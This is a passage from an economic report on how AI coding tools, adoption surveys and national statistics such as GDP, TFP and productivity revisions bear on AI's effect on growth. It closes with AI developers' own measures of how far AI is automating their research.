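Company records cover months of ordinary work, including any changes firms make around the new tools. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized business software company that gave its developers unlimited use of commercial AI tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it is merged into the main program.

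The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the starting level. Some of that increase could have had causes other than AI, such as pressure from management. To account for this, He and colleagues compare each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. They then subtract the change over the same months among coworkers whose use did not change, so the result depends on this comparison.

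| Comparison | Pull requests, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Active developers in April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 |
| Same developer before and after AI, at April 2026 usage | 1.72 |
| The same, after removing changes common to all developers in each month | 1.46 |
| Average effect since adoption, compared only with developers who had not yet adopted | 1.14–1.18 |

The researchers prefer the estimate of 1.46. Neither figure in the last row is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but both average over early months of use, when the gain was smaller. Developers also chose when and how much to use AI. Those with a lot of code to write may use it more for that reason, which would make AI look more effective than it is.

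The company's target gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests, but there is little sign that they did. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than the total number of pull requests. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how much the extra code was worth to customers.

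Code review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. People went from reviewing 89 percent of pull requests to 68 percent, while AI went from reviewing about 19 percent to 84 percent. Human reviewers also commented on fewer of the pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up, but this measure misses undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

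The company is closer to a best case than to a typical firm, because it had unlimited tools and a management committed to AI. Even there, doubling took ten months. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the estimated increase was 12 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Why more code brings few extra products

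Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, follow the gains further towards the finished product. They combine public records from GitHub, where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who uses AI tools, covering more than 100,000 developers. They match each person who adopts a tool with someone who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users today may be using AI privately. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

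| What the researchers count | Multiple after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rises by 180 percent, while software releases rise by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps have multiplied in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, has not increased in any of them.

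These effects are not from a randomized trial either. People may adopt a coding tool when they start a large project, which would raise their activity anyway. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to coding tools without AI. Their estimate for automatic completion can also be compared with a field experiment on the same tool. The smaller effect on releases than on commits is harder to explain by the timing of adoption, since a busy period should raise both.

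Bottlenecks offer one explanation. AI writes code quickly, but people still decide what to build, review the changes and prepare the release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of each stage and the human work needed at the next. At that elasticity, if code and human work start with equal weight in a single stage, doubling the code raises the stage's output by 21 percent, and multiplying it by ten raises output by only 26 percent. With several such stages in a row, an enormous increase in code can lead to only a small increase in products.

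The estimate is close to the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, but it is not independent proof of a bottleneck, because it comes from fitting a model of bottlenecks to the decline between stages. Other causes, such as delay, could produce the same decline. A large program can take more than a year to complete, and users need time to find a new app. If delay is the main cause, releases and then use should catch up without any further improvement in AI.

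The extra code may also be worth little. When code becomes easier to write, developers write programs that were not worth the effort before, just as the respondents in METR's survey may have taken on less valuable tasks. The share of new apps that fail to find a modest audience has risen, which is consistent with this explanation. But people have limited time to spend on apps, so better apps could replace older ones without increasing total use. The data also omit most software that companies write for themselves, where AI could cut costs without adding any downloads.

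Records from companies that automate code review could help distinguish between these explanations. If review is the bottleneck, releases should rise soon after AI takes it over. If the extra code has little value, releases may rise but sales and use will not. The company in He and colleagues' study has automated code review, but the study doesn't track what happens after the pull request.

The estimated effect on growth depends on the measure of output. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so 30 percent more of it, valued at present prices, would give GDP a one-time increase of about 0.6 percent. Treating the rise in commits as the rise in output would make the estimate six times as large.

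### How slowly electricity and computers spread

Many economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expect AI to spread slowly, and the standard precedent is electrification. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. In a 1990 paper comparing the dynamo with the computer, the economic historian Paul David reported that electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. They took about two more decades to reach half.

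Much of the delay came from the buildings. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, so owners had to arrange the machines around the shafts, often on several floors. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor saved some energy but left the layout unchanged. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could build single-storey factories with the machines in order of production. Few owners would tear down a working factory to do this, so productivity rose strongly only in the 1920s.

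Computers spread somewhat faster. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981. The economist Alan Krueger reported in 1993 that about 25 percent of American workers used a computer at work in 1984 and 37 percent in 1989. Productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured such delays more systematically in 2010, using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. This figure can be a poor guide to AI in the United States because it measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, and the average includes many poor countries that received inventions late. Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies arrived sooner than older ones, which gives reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did.

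### How many firms use AI

The longest official series on AI use in American firms comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) documents two changes to the survey's question about AI. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use "in any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no to the first version but would answer yes to the second. Because of an executive order on terminology, the question from October 2026 refers to "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI.

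| Survey period | What the question covers | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | About 10% |
| To 16 November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| To 3 May 2026 | Any business function | 19.5% |
| To 4 October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |
| To 1 November 2026 | Any business function, "Super Intelligence" | 25.0% |

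The figures from November 2025 onwards come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied. The jump from about 10 to 17 percent in late 2025 mostly reflects the broader question. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) finds that the broader question raised the reported rate by 159 percent in manufacturing but only 47 percent in professional services. Many manufacturers were apparently using AI in their offices but not in production. The later change of name seems to have had little effect, since the share was 24.2 percent in the first survey that used the new name.

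Under the broader question, the share of firms using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points in 46 weeks, or about 8 points a year. Under the narrower question, it had risen by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025. At 8 points a year, half of American firms would use AI by late 2029. Firms' plans suggest that the rise will continue. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 20 to 23 percent of firms surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months. Actual use has since reached or passed that range. EIG, a think tank, notes that expected use began to rise about six months before actual use did in early 2025.

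Other surveys produce much higher figures because they count different things. For late 2025, Allen reports that 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI at work, and 78 percent of the workforce worked at firms that used AI in some way. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only about 27 percent of workers, and the largest firms use AI most. Weighting by employment therefore raises the Census figure from 18 to 32 percent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a special Census questionnaire. The remaining differences probably reflect how the questions are worded and who answers them. An executive may count a small pilot project that someone filling out the Census survey would ignore.

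In McKinsey's 2026 survey, as quoted in Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026*, 40 percent of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. Only 37 percent of all respondents reported any positive effect of AI on operating profit. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and its survey measures the share of managers who report a project rather than the share of work that AI does.

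### Whether AI will follow the old timetable

AI use among large US firms has risen since the start of 2026, when there was a reasonable case that adoption had stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cited a fall in Census figures for the largest firms, and a survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work dropped from 46 to 37 percent between June and September 2025. Willison finds that, among firms with at least 250 employees, use on the broader Census question then rose from around 30 percent in early 2026 to 40.7 percent in October. Podnikatel.cz's *Zdvojnásobil se počet českých firem, které používají AI* reports that the number of Czech firms using AI has doubled, and that nearly three-quarters of large firms there now use it.

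AI is spreading among workers faster than computers did. Three years after ChatGPT's release, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work, compared with 25 percent who used computers three years after the launch of the IBM PC. AI can spread quickly because it runs on computers and internet connections that firms already have, so employees can start using it without waiting for new machines.

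But the electrification figures measure how much factory power came from electric motors, a stricter test than whether a factory used any electricity. The closest equivalent for AI would be the share of work people do with it, and that share is still small. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. In the Federal Reserve note, only 12 percent of American workers used generative AI at work every day. Among American firms that use AI, 57 percent use it in three or fewer business functions.

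A survey of small businesses shows the same gap between using AI and organising work around it. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86 percent of businesses that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme use AI, but only 15 percent have fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners who join such a programme are probably more ambitious than most, so neither figure applies to small businesses in general.

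In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three, or a little under half a point a year. That annual rate is several times Acemoglu's estimate and somewhat below Aghion and Bunel's. The executives may misjudge what AI does for them, as the developers in METR's first trial did, but they have the advantage of having seen their firms' accounts.

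The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that AI will need decades to reach most firms, but supports the claim that firms need time to reorganise around it. The software company that He and colleagues studied gained far more in its newer repositories than in its older ones, much as factory owners gained more from electric motors in new buildings. Adapting software could still take less time than replacing factories, especially if AI does some of the work. Repeated surveys of the share of working hours that involve AI, and of the tasks firms have stopped assigning to people, would test this better than another count of users.

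Slow diffusion is also a better reason to expect modest growth in the early 2030s than in the late 2040s. Suppose the AI available in 2030 could eventually double output per hour. If firms adopted it evenly over ten years, it would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth in the 2030s and nothing afterwards. If they took thirty years, it would add about 2.3 points a year until 2060. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expects annual growth in the late 2040s to be 1.5 points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Over thirty years, an extra 1.5 points a year adds up to about 56 percent. A forecaster who expects AI to do most human work by 2030, and to spread no more slowly than electricity, needs another reason to expect such a small total gain.

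## What national statistics can and cannot detect

AI's effect on growth should eventually appear in GDP and total factor productivity (TFP), however slowly firms reorganise around it. National accounts cover the whole economy, so forecasters don't have to generalise from a few programmers or one company. But the accounts miss some of what AI produces and record some of its effects in the wrong years. GDP and TFP growth also vary so much from year to year that even a large change takes years to confirm.

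### How statisticians build GDP and TFP

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. To get real growth, statisticians divide the spending in each category by a price index. They don't count what firms use up in production, because the price of the final product already includes it. If a law firm pays $1,000 for an AI service, GDP rises only if the firm then does more legal work or its staff have time to produce something else.

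For its main TFP series, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) starts from GDP and removes government, non-profit institutions, households and farms. The series therefore excludes any effects of AI on state schools and non-profit hospitals. The BLS calculates TFP by dividing an index of output by an index of combined labour and capital inputs. It measures labour in hours, giving more weight to groups of workers with higher pay. For capital, it estimates the services of 90 types of asset in 61 groups of industries and weights each asset by what it would cost to rent. In 2025 capital input grew by 2.7 percent and labour input by 1.1 percent. Combined inputs grew by 1.7 percent, which implies a weight of just under 0.4 on capital.

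The figures for 2025, the latest year, are rougher because they use six broad classes of asset instead of 90. AI servers are in the same class as lorries and machine tools.

### Where AI escapes or distorts the figures

Measured consumption excludes free services. Suppose a household stops paying an accountant $300 for its tax return and uses a free chatbot instead. It gets much the same service, but measured consumption falls by $300 until the household spends the money on something else. Forecasts of GDP growth therefore cover only what statisticians will count, and may leave out much of what AI is worth to its users.

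National statistics also easily miss improvements in quality. If AI lets a lawyer draft contracts in half the time and she halves her fee, the price index falls and measured real output per hour rises. If she charges the same fee for a better contract, measured real output rises only if statisticians can tell how much better it is. They can do this fairly well for computers, which have measurable speed and memory, but hardly at all for legal advice.

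Data centres distort the figures in the other direction because they raise GDP before they make anyone more productive. Imports offset part of this increase. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $6 billion and GDP rises by $4 billion. The finished data centre counts as capital, so it raises TFP only if output grows by more than the extra capital would normally produce. If half the chips sit idle, capital input still rises and measured TFP falls.

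The intangible assets that the BLS counts as capital (software, research, and artistic works such as films) accounted for 1.6 percentage points of the 2.7 percent growth in capital input in 2024, compared with 0.5 points for equipment. These assets include an AI company's research on its own software. But if an insurer spends a year retraining staff, cleaning up its records and redesigning how it handles claims so that AI can do more of the work, the accounts treat most of that effort as an ordinary cost.

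### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how omitting firms' investment in reorganisation distorts measured productivity. While a firm reorganises, statisticians count the hours its staff spend on it but not the improved organisation they create, so measured productivity is too low. When the improved organisation later raises output, statisticians credit the increase to total factor productivity (TFP) because they never counted the investment behind it.

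In the following invented economy, workers and ordinary machines always supply the same 100 units of input, and true productivity never changes. Firms divert some of their effort to reorganising around AI, an investment that national statistics don't count. Each unit of this investment adds 0.2 units to output in every later year.

| Year | Uncounted investment | True output | Measured output | Measured TFP growth | True TFP growth |
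|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 2 | 100.0 | 98.0 | −2.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 100.4 | 96.4 | −1.6% | 0% |
| 3 | 4 | 101.2 | 97.2 | +0.8% | 0% |
| 4 | 2 | 102.0 | 100.0 | +2.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 102.4 | 102.4 | +2.4% | 0% |

True output rises by 2.4 percent only because firms have built more capital, so true TFP stays the same. In the official figures, an apparent boom follows two bad years. If true TFP were growing by 1 percent a year, each figure in the measured column would be about a percentage point higher, and measured growth would rise from −1 to nearly 4 percent with no change in the underlying rate.

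In units of output, the error in TFP growth each year is the increase in what uncounted capital contributes minus the increase in uncounted investment. In year 4, for example, the contribution rises by 0.8 and investment falls by 2, so measured output rises by 2.8 units, or 2.9 percent, all of which counts as TFP growth. A high but steady level of uncounted investment therefore barely distorts growth figures. To hide one percentage point of TFP growth every year, uncounted investment would have to rise each year by at least 1 percent of output. In an economy the size of America's, that would be about $900 billion a year after three years, and a tenth of output after ten. The J-curve can therefore hide a moderate gain from AI for a few years, but not a large one for decades.

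Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 percent higher than the official figure if it had counted the intangible assets that go with computer hardware and software. They inferred the value of those assets from the stock market, reasoning that investors pay for a firm's organisation as well as its equipment. The same method would be risky for AI today, because high share prices may also reflect expected monopoly profits or a bubble. Without an independent measure of intangible investment, economists can use the J-curve to explain away any disappointing productivity figure.

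### How long a change takes to show

Even perfect accounts would reveal a change in the growth rate slowly, because TFP growth varies a great deal from year to year. If it varies with a standard deviation of s points, the average over n years has a standard error of s/√n. A lasting rise of d points stands two standard errors clear of a known baseline after:

n = (2s/d)²

With s at 1.5, a rise of 1 point takes nine years to detect and a rise of 0.5 points takes 36. Official data give somewhat different values of s. The standard deviation of yearly growth in the BLS index of TFP is 1.07 points from 1988 to 2025 and 1.73 points from 1949 to 2025, calculated from *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a table in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. The shorter period is probably the better guide because, according to FRED, the BLS links two datasets with different industry classifications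 at 1987. But an AI boom followed by a crash could bring back the larger swings of earlier decades.

| Lasting rise in TFP growth | A forecast of about this size | Years needed, s = 1.07 | Years for an 80% chance, s = 1.07 | Years needed, s = 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey, late 2040s | 18 | 37 | 48 |
| 0.68 points | Aghion and Bunel | 10 | 20 | 26 |
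| 1.0 points | The same economists, rapid scenario, 2025–29 | 4.6 | 9 | 12 |
| 1.5 points | The same economists, rapid scenario, late 2040s | 2.0 | 4 | 5 |

The 0.07-point rise in annual TFP growth that Acemoglu projects would take more than 900 years to detect, so national TFP figures cannot confirm his projection. They could rule it out if growth rose by much more and nothing else explained the rise. A jump of 10 points would be clear in its first year. National statistics can therefore identify explosive growth once it has begun, but they are little help in choosing between the moderate forecasts.

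The calculation understates the wait in several ways. When the expected rise equals two standard errors, the measured rise has only an even chance of being that large. For an 80 percent chance, the wait roughly doubles, as the fourth column shows. The formula also assumes that AI raises growth all at once, on a known date. If AI's contribution instead grew by 0.1 percentage points each year, the average rise since the start would exceed two standard errors only after about 12 years, when TFP would already be growing 1.2 percentage points faster than before.

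The baseline also has to be estimated. If economists use the 38 years since 1987, the time needed to detect a 1-point rise increases from 4.6 years to 5.2, and the time for a half-point rise increases from 18 years to 35. If they use only the 12 years of slow growth from 2007 to 2019, the baseline is too uncertain for them ever to detect a half-point rise. The formula also treats each year as independent of the last. If good years tend to come in runs, all these waits are longer.

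A few years of TFP data can establish little. TFP growth averaged 1.3 percent from 2023 to 2025, about half a percentage point above the average since 1987. With three years of data, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points, so chance could easily account for the difference. Including 2022, when TFP fell by 1.1 percent, lowers the average to 0.7 percent, below the long-run rate.

### American productivity through the third quarter of 2026

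US GDP grew fast in the third quarter of 2026, at an annualized rate of 4.3 percent, which is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), citing the BLS release of 5 November, reports that labour productivity in nonfarm business rose at a rate of 3.6 percent, with output up 3.7 percent and hours worked up only 0.1 percent. GDP was revised upward after that release, so the BLS may raise its productivity figure too.

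Comparisons over longer periods are more informative. The table combines the BLS figures with *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) and the quarterly TFP series, both from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity, nonfarm business | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Labour productivity, nonfarm business | Since the end of 2019 | 2.2% |
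| Labour productivity, nonfarm business | 2007–19 | 1.5% |
| Labour productivity, all business | Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% |
| Labour productivity, all business | 2005–22 | 1.5% |
| Labour productivity, all business | 1996–2004 | 3.3% |
| TFP, all business | Four quarters to mid-2026 | 1.1% |
| TFP adjusted for utilization, all business | Four quarters to mid-2026 | −0.4% |

Labour productivity has clearly grown faster than in the 2010s, though more slowly than in the computer boom. TFP shows much less sign of accelerating. The last row adjusts TFP for estimated changes in utilization, meaning how hard firms are working the people and machines they already have. If a factory adds a night shift, for example, it gets more output from the same machines without better technology. The San Francisco Fed estimates that utilization rose by about 1.5 percent over the four quarters, more than TFP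 did.

The adjusted series fell at an annualized rate of more than 2 percent in each of the first two quarters of 2026, after rising at 2.35 percent in the third quarter of 2025. American technology can hardly have improved and then deteriorated that quickly, so measurement error or other short-term disturbances must account for much of the movement. These declines are therefore poor evidence that efficiency is falling, although the series is still reasonable evidence that a broad gain in efficiency has not yet appeared.

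### What economists think is behind the figures

Economists disagree about what recent productivity growth shows. Labour productivity in the first quarter of 2026 was 2.9 percent higher than a year earlier. Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, an analysis for the Productivity Institute in Britain, describes this as a revival of productivity growth. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a fund manager's commentary, attributes most of it to arithmetic, because employment was flat and spending on AI equipment raised output while requiring little labour. Two quarters later the yearly figure had fallen to 2.1 percent, largely because the comparison no longer included the exceptionally strong summer of 2025. Because the figure changes so easily, it gives little support to either interpretation.

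GSFM's explanation is weaker than it looks, because imported chips add nothing to GDP and much of the rest of a data centre is building and electrical work, which takes plenty of labour. AI investment can still raise productivity later by giving workers more computing power. The San Francisco Fed itself explains the gap between labour productivity and TFP in this way, saying that workers have better tools but the broader gains have yet to arrive.

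Changes in the workforce could also affect output per hour. First Trust, an investment company, points out that net immigration has almost stopped and government employment has fallen unusually fast while the economy has kept growing. Lower immigration could raise output per hour if the missing workers would have held jobs with below-average productivity. The fall in government employment can't raise it directly, because the business-sector statistics exclude government workers' output and hours. 22V Research (2026) considers it far too early to count on faster growth, because much of the economy has gone through something like a recession and a rebound since 2022.

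The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy is now in a period of high trend productivity growth. The model assumes that trend growth stays near a high or a low rate for long periods and occasionally switches between them. With data to the end of 2025, the probability is 57 percent using labour productivity and 21 percent using TFP. The weak TFP figures for the first half of 2026 came later and would probably lower the 21 percent estimate.

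The San Francisco Fed finds some grounds for optimism in the 1990s. Labour productivity began to pull ahead of TFP in about mid-1996, much as it has recently. When the bank's economists gave the model only data up to 1997, it also produced rising but inconclusive probabilities, although the boom was already under way. Economists at the time knew even less because they had to rely on preliminary figures. But this comparison uses a period already known to have had a boom. Labour productivity should pull ahead of TFP in any period of heavy investment, even if the investment turns out to be wasted. The comparison therefore shows that today's figures are compatible with a coming boom, but gives little indication of how likely one is.

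Hardly any of this evidence separates AI from other influences on productivity. Earlier surveys of executives found that AI had so far had little effect on their firms, and Mutikani writes in the Reuters report *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* that economists and policymakers still hope AI spending will raise productivity.

### Revisions as large as the effect

Analysts also have to work with figures that the BLS later changes. The table shows some recent examples.

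| Figure | First or earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity, third quarter of 2025, annualized | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Labour productivity, fourth quarter of 2025, annualized | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Labour productivity, first quarter of 2026, annualized | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Labour productivity, second quarter of 2026, annualized | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Average labour productivity growth since the end of 2019 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
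| TFP in private business, 2024 | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Trading Economics, a data service, reported the fourth-quarter revision, and Quartz (2026) reported the first-quarter one. In both cases the BLS had first overestimated output. The average since 2019 changed because, according to the BLS, new data lowered the estimate of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged. The BLS raised its estimate of 2024 TFP growth from 1.3 to 1.5 percent in December 2025 (BLS 2025), and then to 1.6 percent in March 2026. The total revision of 0.3 percentage points is more than four times the yearly effect that Acemoglu expects from AI.

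### What price to put on AI

Real output is spending divided by a price index, and economists have no agreed way to construct that index for AI services. Companies often charge by the token, a piece of text a few letters long. The price of a token from a model of fixed ability has fallen steeply, but newer models may use many more tokens to work through the same problem. A household may also pay the same monthly subscription for a chatbot that improves every few months.

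Suppose household spending on AI services rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percent of GDP in a year while the rest of the economy does not change. Over the same year, the price of tokens from models of a given ability falls by 90 percent, but a typical task uses five times as many tokens. The table shows how much AI would add to GDP growth, depending on the price index used.

| What the index tracks | Change in price | Real output of AI services | Added to GDP growth |
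|---|---|---|---|
| The monthly subscription | None | 2 times | 0.1 points |
| The cost of completing a typical task | Halves | 4 times | 0.2 points |
| The price of a token at fixed ability | Falls tenfold | 20 times | 0.5 points |

These figures assume that statisticians update the index's weights every quarter. If they updated them only once a year, the last figure would be about 1.0 points, because the index would weight the rapidly growing service by an outdated, higher price. A similar distortion from computers was one reason the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces America's GDP figures, stopped using fixed weights in 1996.

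The price of a completed task would be the closest measure of what users pay for, but estimates of it conflict. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen about five- to tenfold a year, around the bottom of the wide range that Tadepalli reports. Estimates differ because researchers choose different tests, levels of ability and periods. The steepest declines are also a poor basis for a price index, because they often apply to abilities that customers no longer want once better models are available.

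Statisticians usually measure price changes by following the price of an identical product, which can miss most of the improvement in AI. Developers may leave a model's price unchanged until they replace it with a better one, and the index then leaves out the difference in quality between the two. Statisticians dealt with the same problem in computers by estimating how much buyers pay for speed and memory. For AI, they would need a comparable measure of what a model can do for its users, and test scores are only loosely related to that.

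The choice of price index matters less for GDP when businesses buy the AI. If the index misses a fall in price, statisticians understate both how much AI companies produce and how much AI their customers use, and the two errors cancel. The errors remain in the figures for individual industries, so law firms that had only bought more AI would appear to have become more efficient. For imported chips, the errors in investment and imports also cancel in GDP, but statisticians still understate the capital stock, which makes measured TFP too high.

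### What statistical agencies are changing

The change most relevant to AI is in the System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring GDP. The edition that the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted in 2025 counts data that firms produce and use over several years as investment, valued mainly at its production cost. It also lists AI separately within software. Countries will need until about 2030 to apply the new edition. Counting data as investment would capture part of the unmeasured investment behind the J-curve, since preparing data is one of the large costs of adopting AI, but retraining staff and redesigning work would still not count as investment. The price problem would also remain, because the cost of producing data can differ greatly from its value.

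In November 2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics adopted a new headline measure of labour productivity. The switch had nothing to do with AI, but it changed measured productivity growth by more than many estimates of AI's effect. The new measure builds up total hours from separate data on jobs, workers and hours, with adjustments for sickness, holidays and overtime. According to News Anyway's *UK output per hour rises 2.5 per cent year on year* (2026), output per hour grew by an average of 1.3 percent a year from 1997 to 2024 under the new method, compared with 1.1 percent under the old one. The estimates of output did not change, so the revised estimates of hours worked account for the whole increase in the 27-year total, from 34.0 to 40.7 percent.

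## How AI developers measure the automation of their own research

If AI speeds up AI research, the first evidence will appear inside the companies that build AI, well before GDP or productivity changes. Forecasts of a sudden acceleration depend on this research. For example, the six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues assumes that AI does all research on AI software. A handful of companies do most of the work on leading models, but no statistical office surveys that work, and the companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret.

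Much of the evidence stays unpublished even when a developer lets in an outside evaluator. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access and left it free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

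### What the companies publish

Anthropic has published figures in *When AI builds itself* and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and OpenAI in *Research acceleration* (2026). The table lists the main ones, along with METR's time horizon, the only figure here from an outside organisation.

| Measure | Latest figure | What it counts | Who measured it |
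|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI, Anthropic | Over 80%, May 2026 | Lines added to the company's main codebase | Anthropic |
| Code per engineer, Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level, second quarter of 2026 | Lines added per day by the typical engineer | Anthropic |
| Research work that Claude "leads" | 26%, August 2026 | Work AI can mostly complete from a general instruction | Anthropic, with Claude as judge |
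| Effort by AI agents, OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, August 2026 | Work logged by agents | OpenAI |
| Speed-up of a small training program | 52 times, April 2026 | Running time of code that Claude rewrites | Anthropic |
| Output of Anthropic's research staff | 4 times, March 2026 | Median answer in a poll of 130 employees | The employees |
| Time horizon, Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Length of task AI completes half the time | METR |

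### Why most of the code need not be most of the research

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. Anthropic now puts the share at over 80 percent. It considers this estimate conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's contributions and ordinary software generates some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 percent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

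Suppose a researcher used to write 1,000 lines of code a month for her experiments. She still writes those lines herself, but AI now adds 4,000 lines of charts, tests and small tools that she would otherwise have skipped. AI writes 80 percent of her code, and the total is five times as large, but her experiments finish no sooner. If her experiments had needed those 4,000 lines, AI's share would be the same but the gain would be much larger.

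Even when AI writes useful code, it saves researchers time only on programming. If programming takes two days of a ten-day experiment, AI that writes all the code instantly makes research only 1.25 times as fast.

In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a blog post with a guess that engineers whose code was 90 percent AI-written would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Other extra work is useful but hard to count as time saved. In an example from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic lists the project among work that would not have happened without AI. Anthropic says that its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain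 in productivity. It also says that human review has become a bottleneck, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

### Research work that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring research because it covers more than code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

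To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most detailed level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic concedes that the industry has no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

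An index that measures the share of tasks above a threshold can also rise much faster than the work changes. Suppose AI could do 70 percent of every task in February and 85 percent in August, and a judge counts AI as leading a task once it can do 80 percent of it. The index would rise from 0 to 100 percent, while the work left to people would only halve, from 30 to 15 percent.

The 26 percent is also not comparable with the 13 percent threshold in Davidson and colleagues' model, which counts only tasks at the equivalent of AL5.

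### OpenAI's research intern

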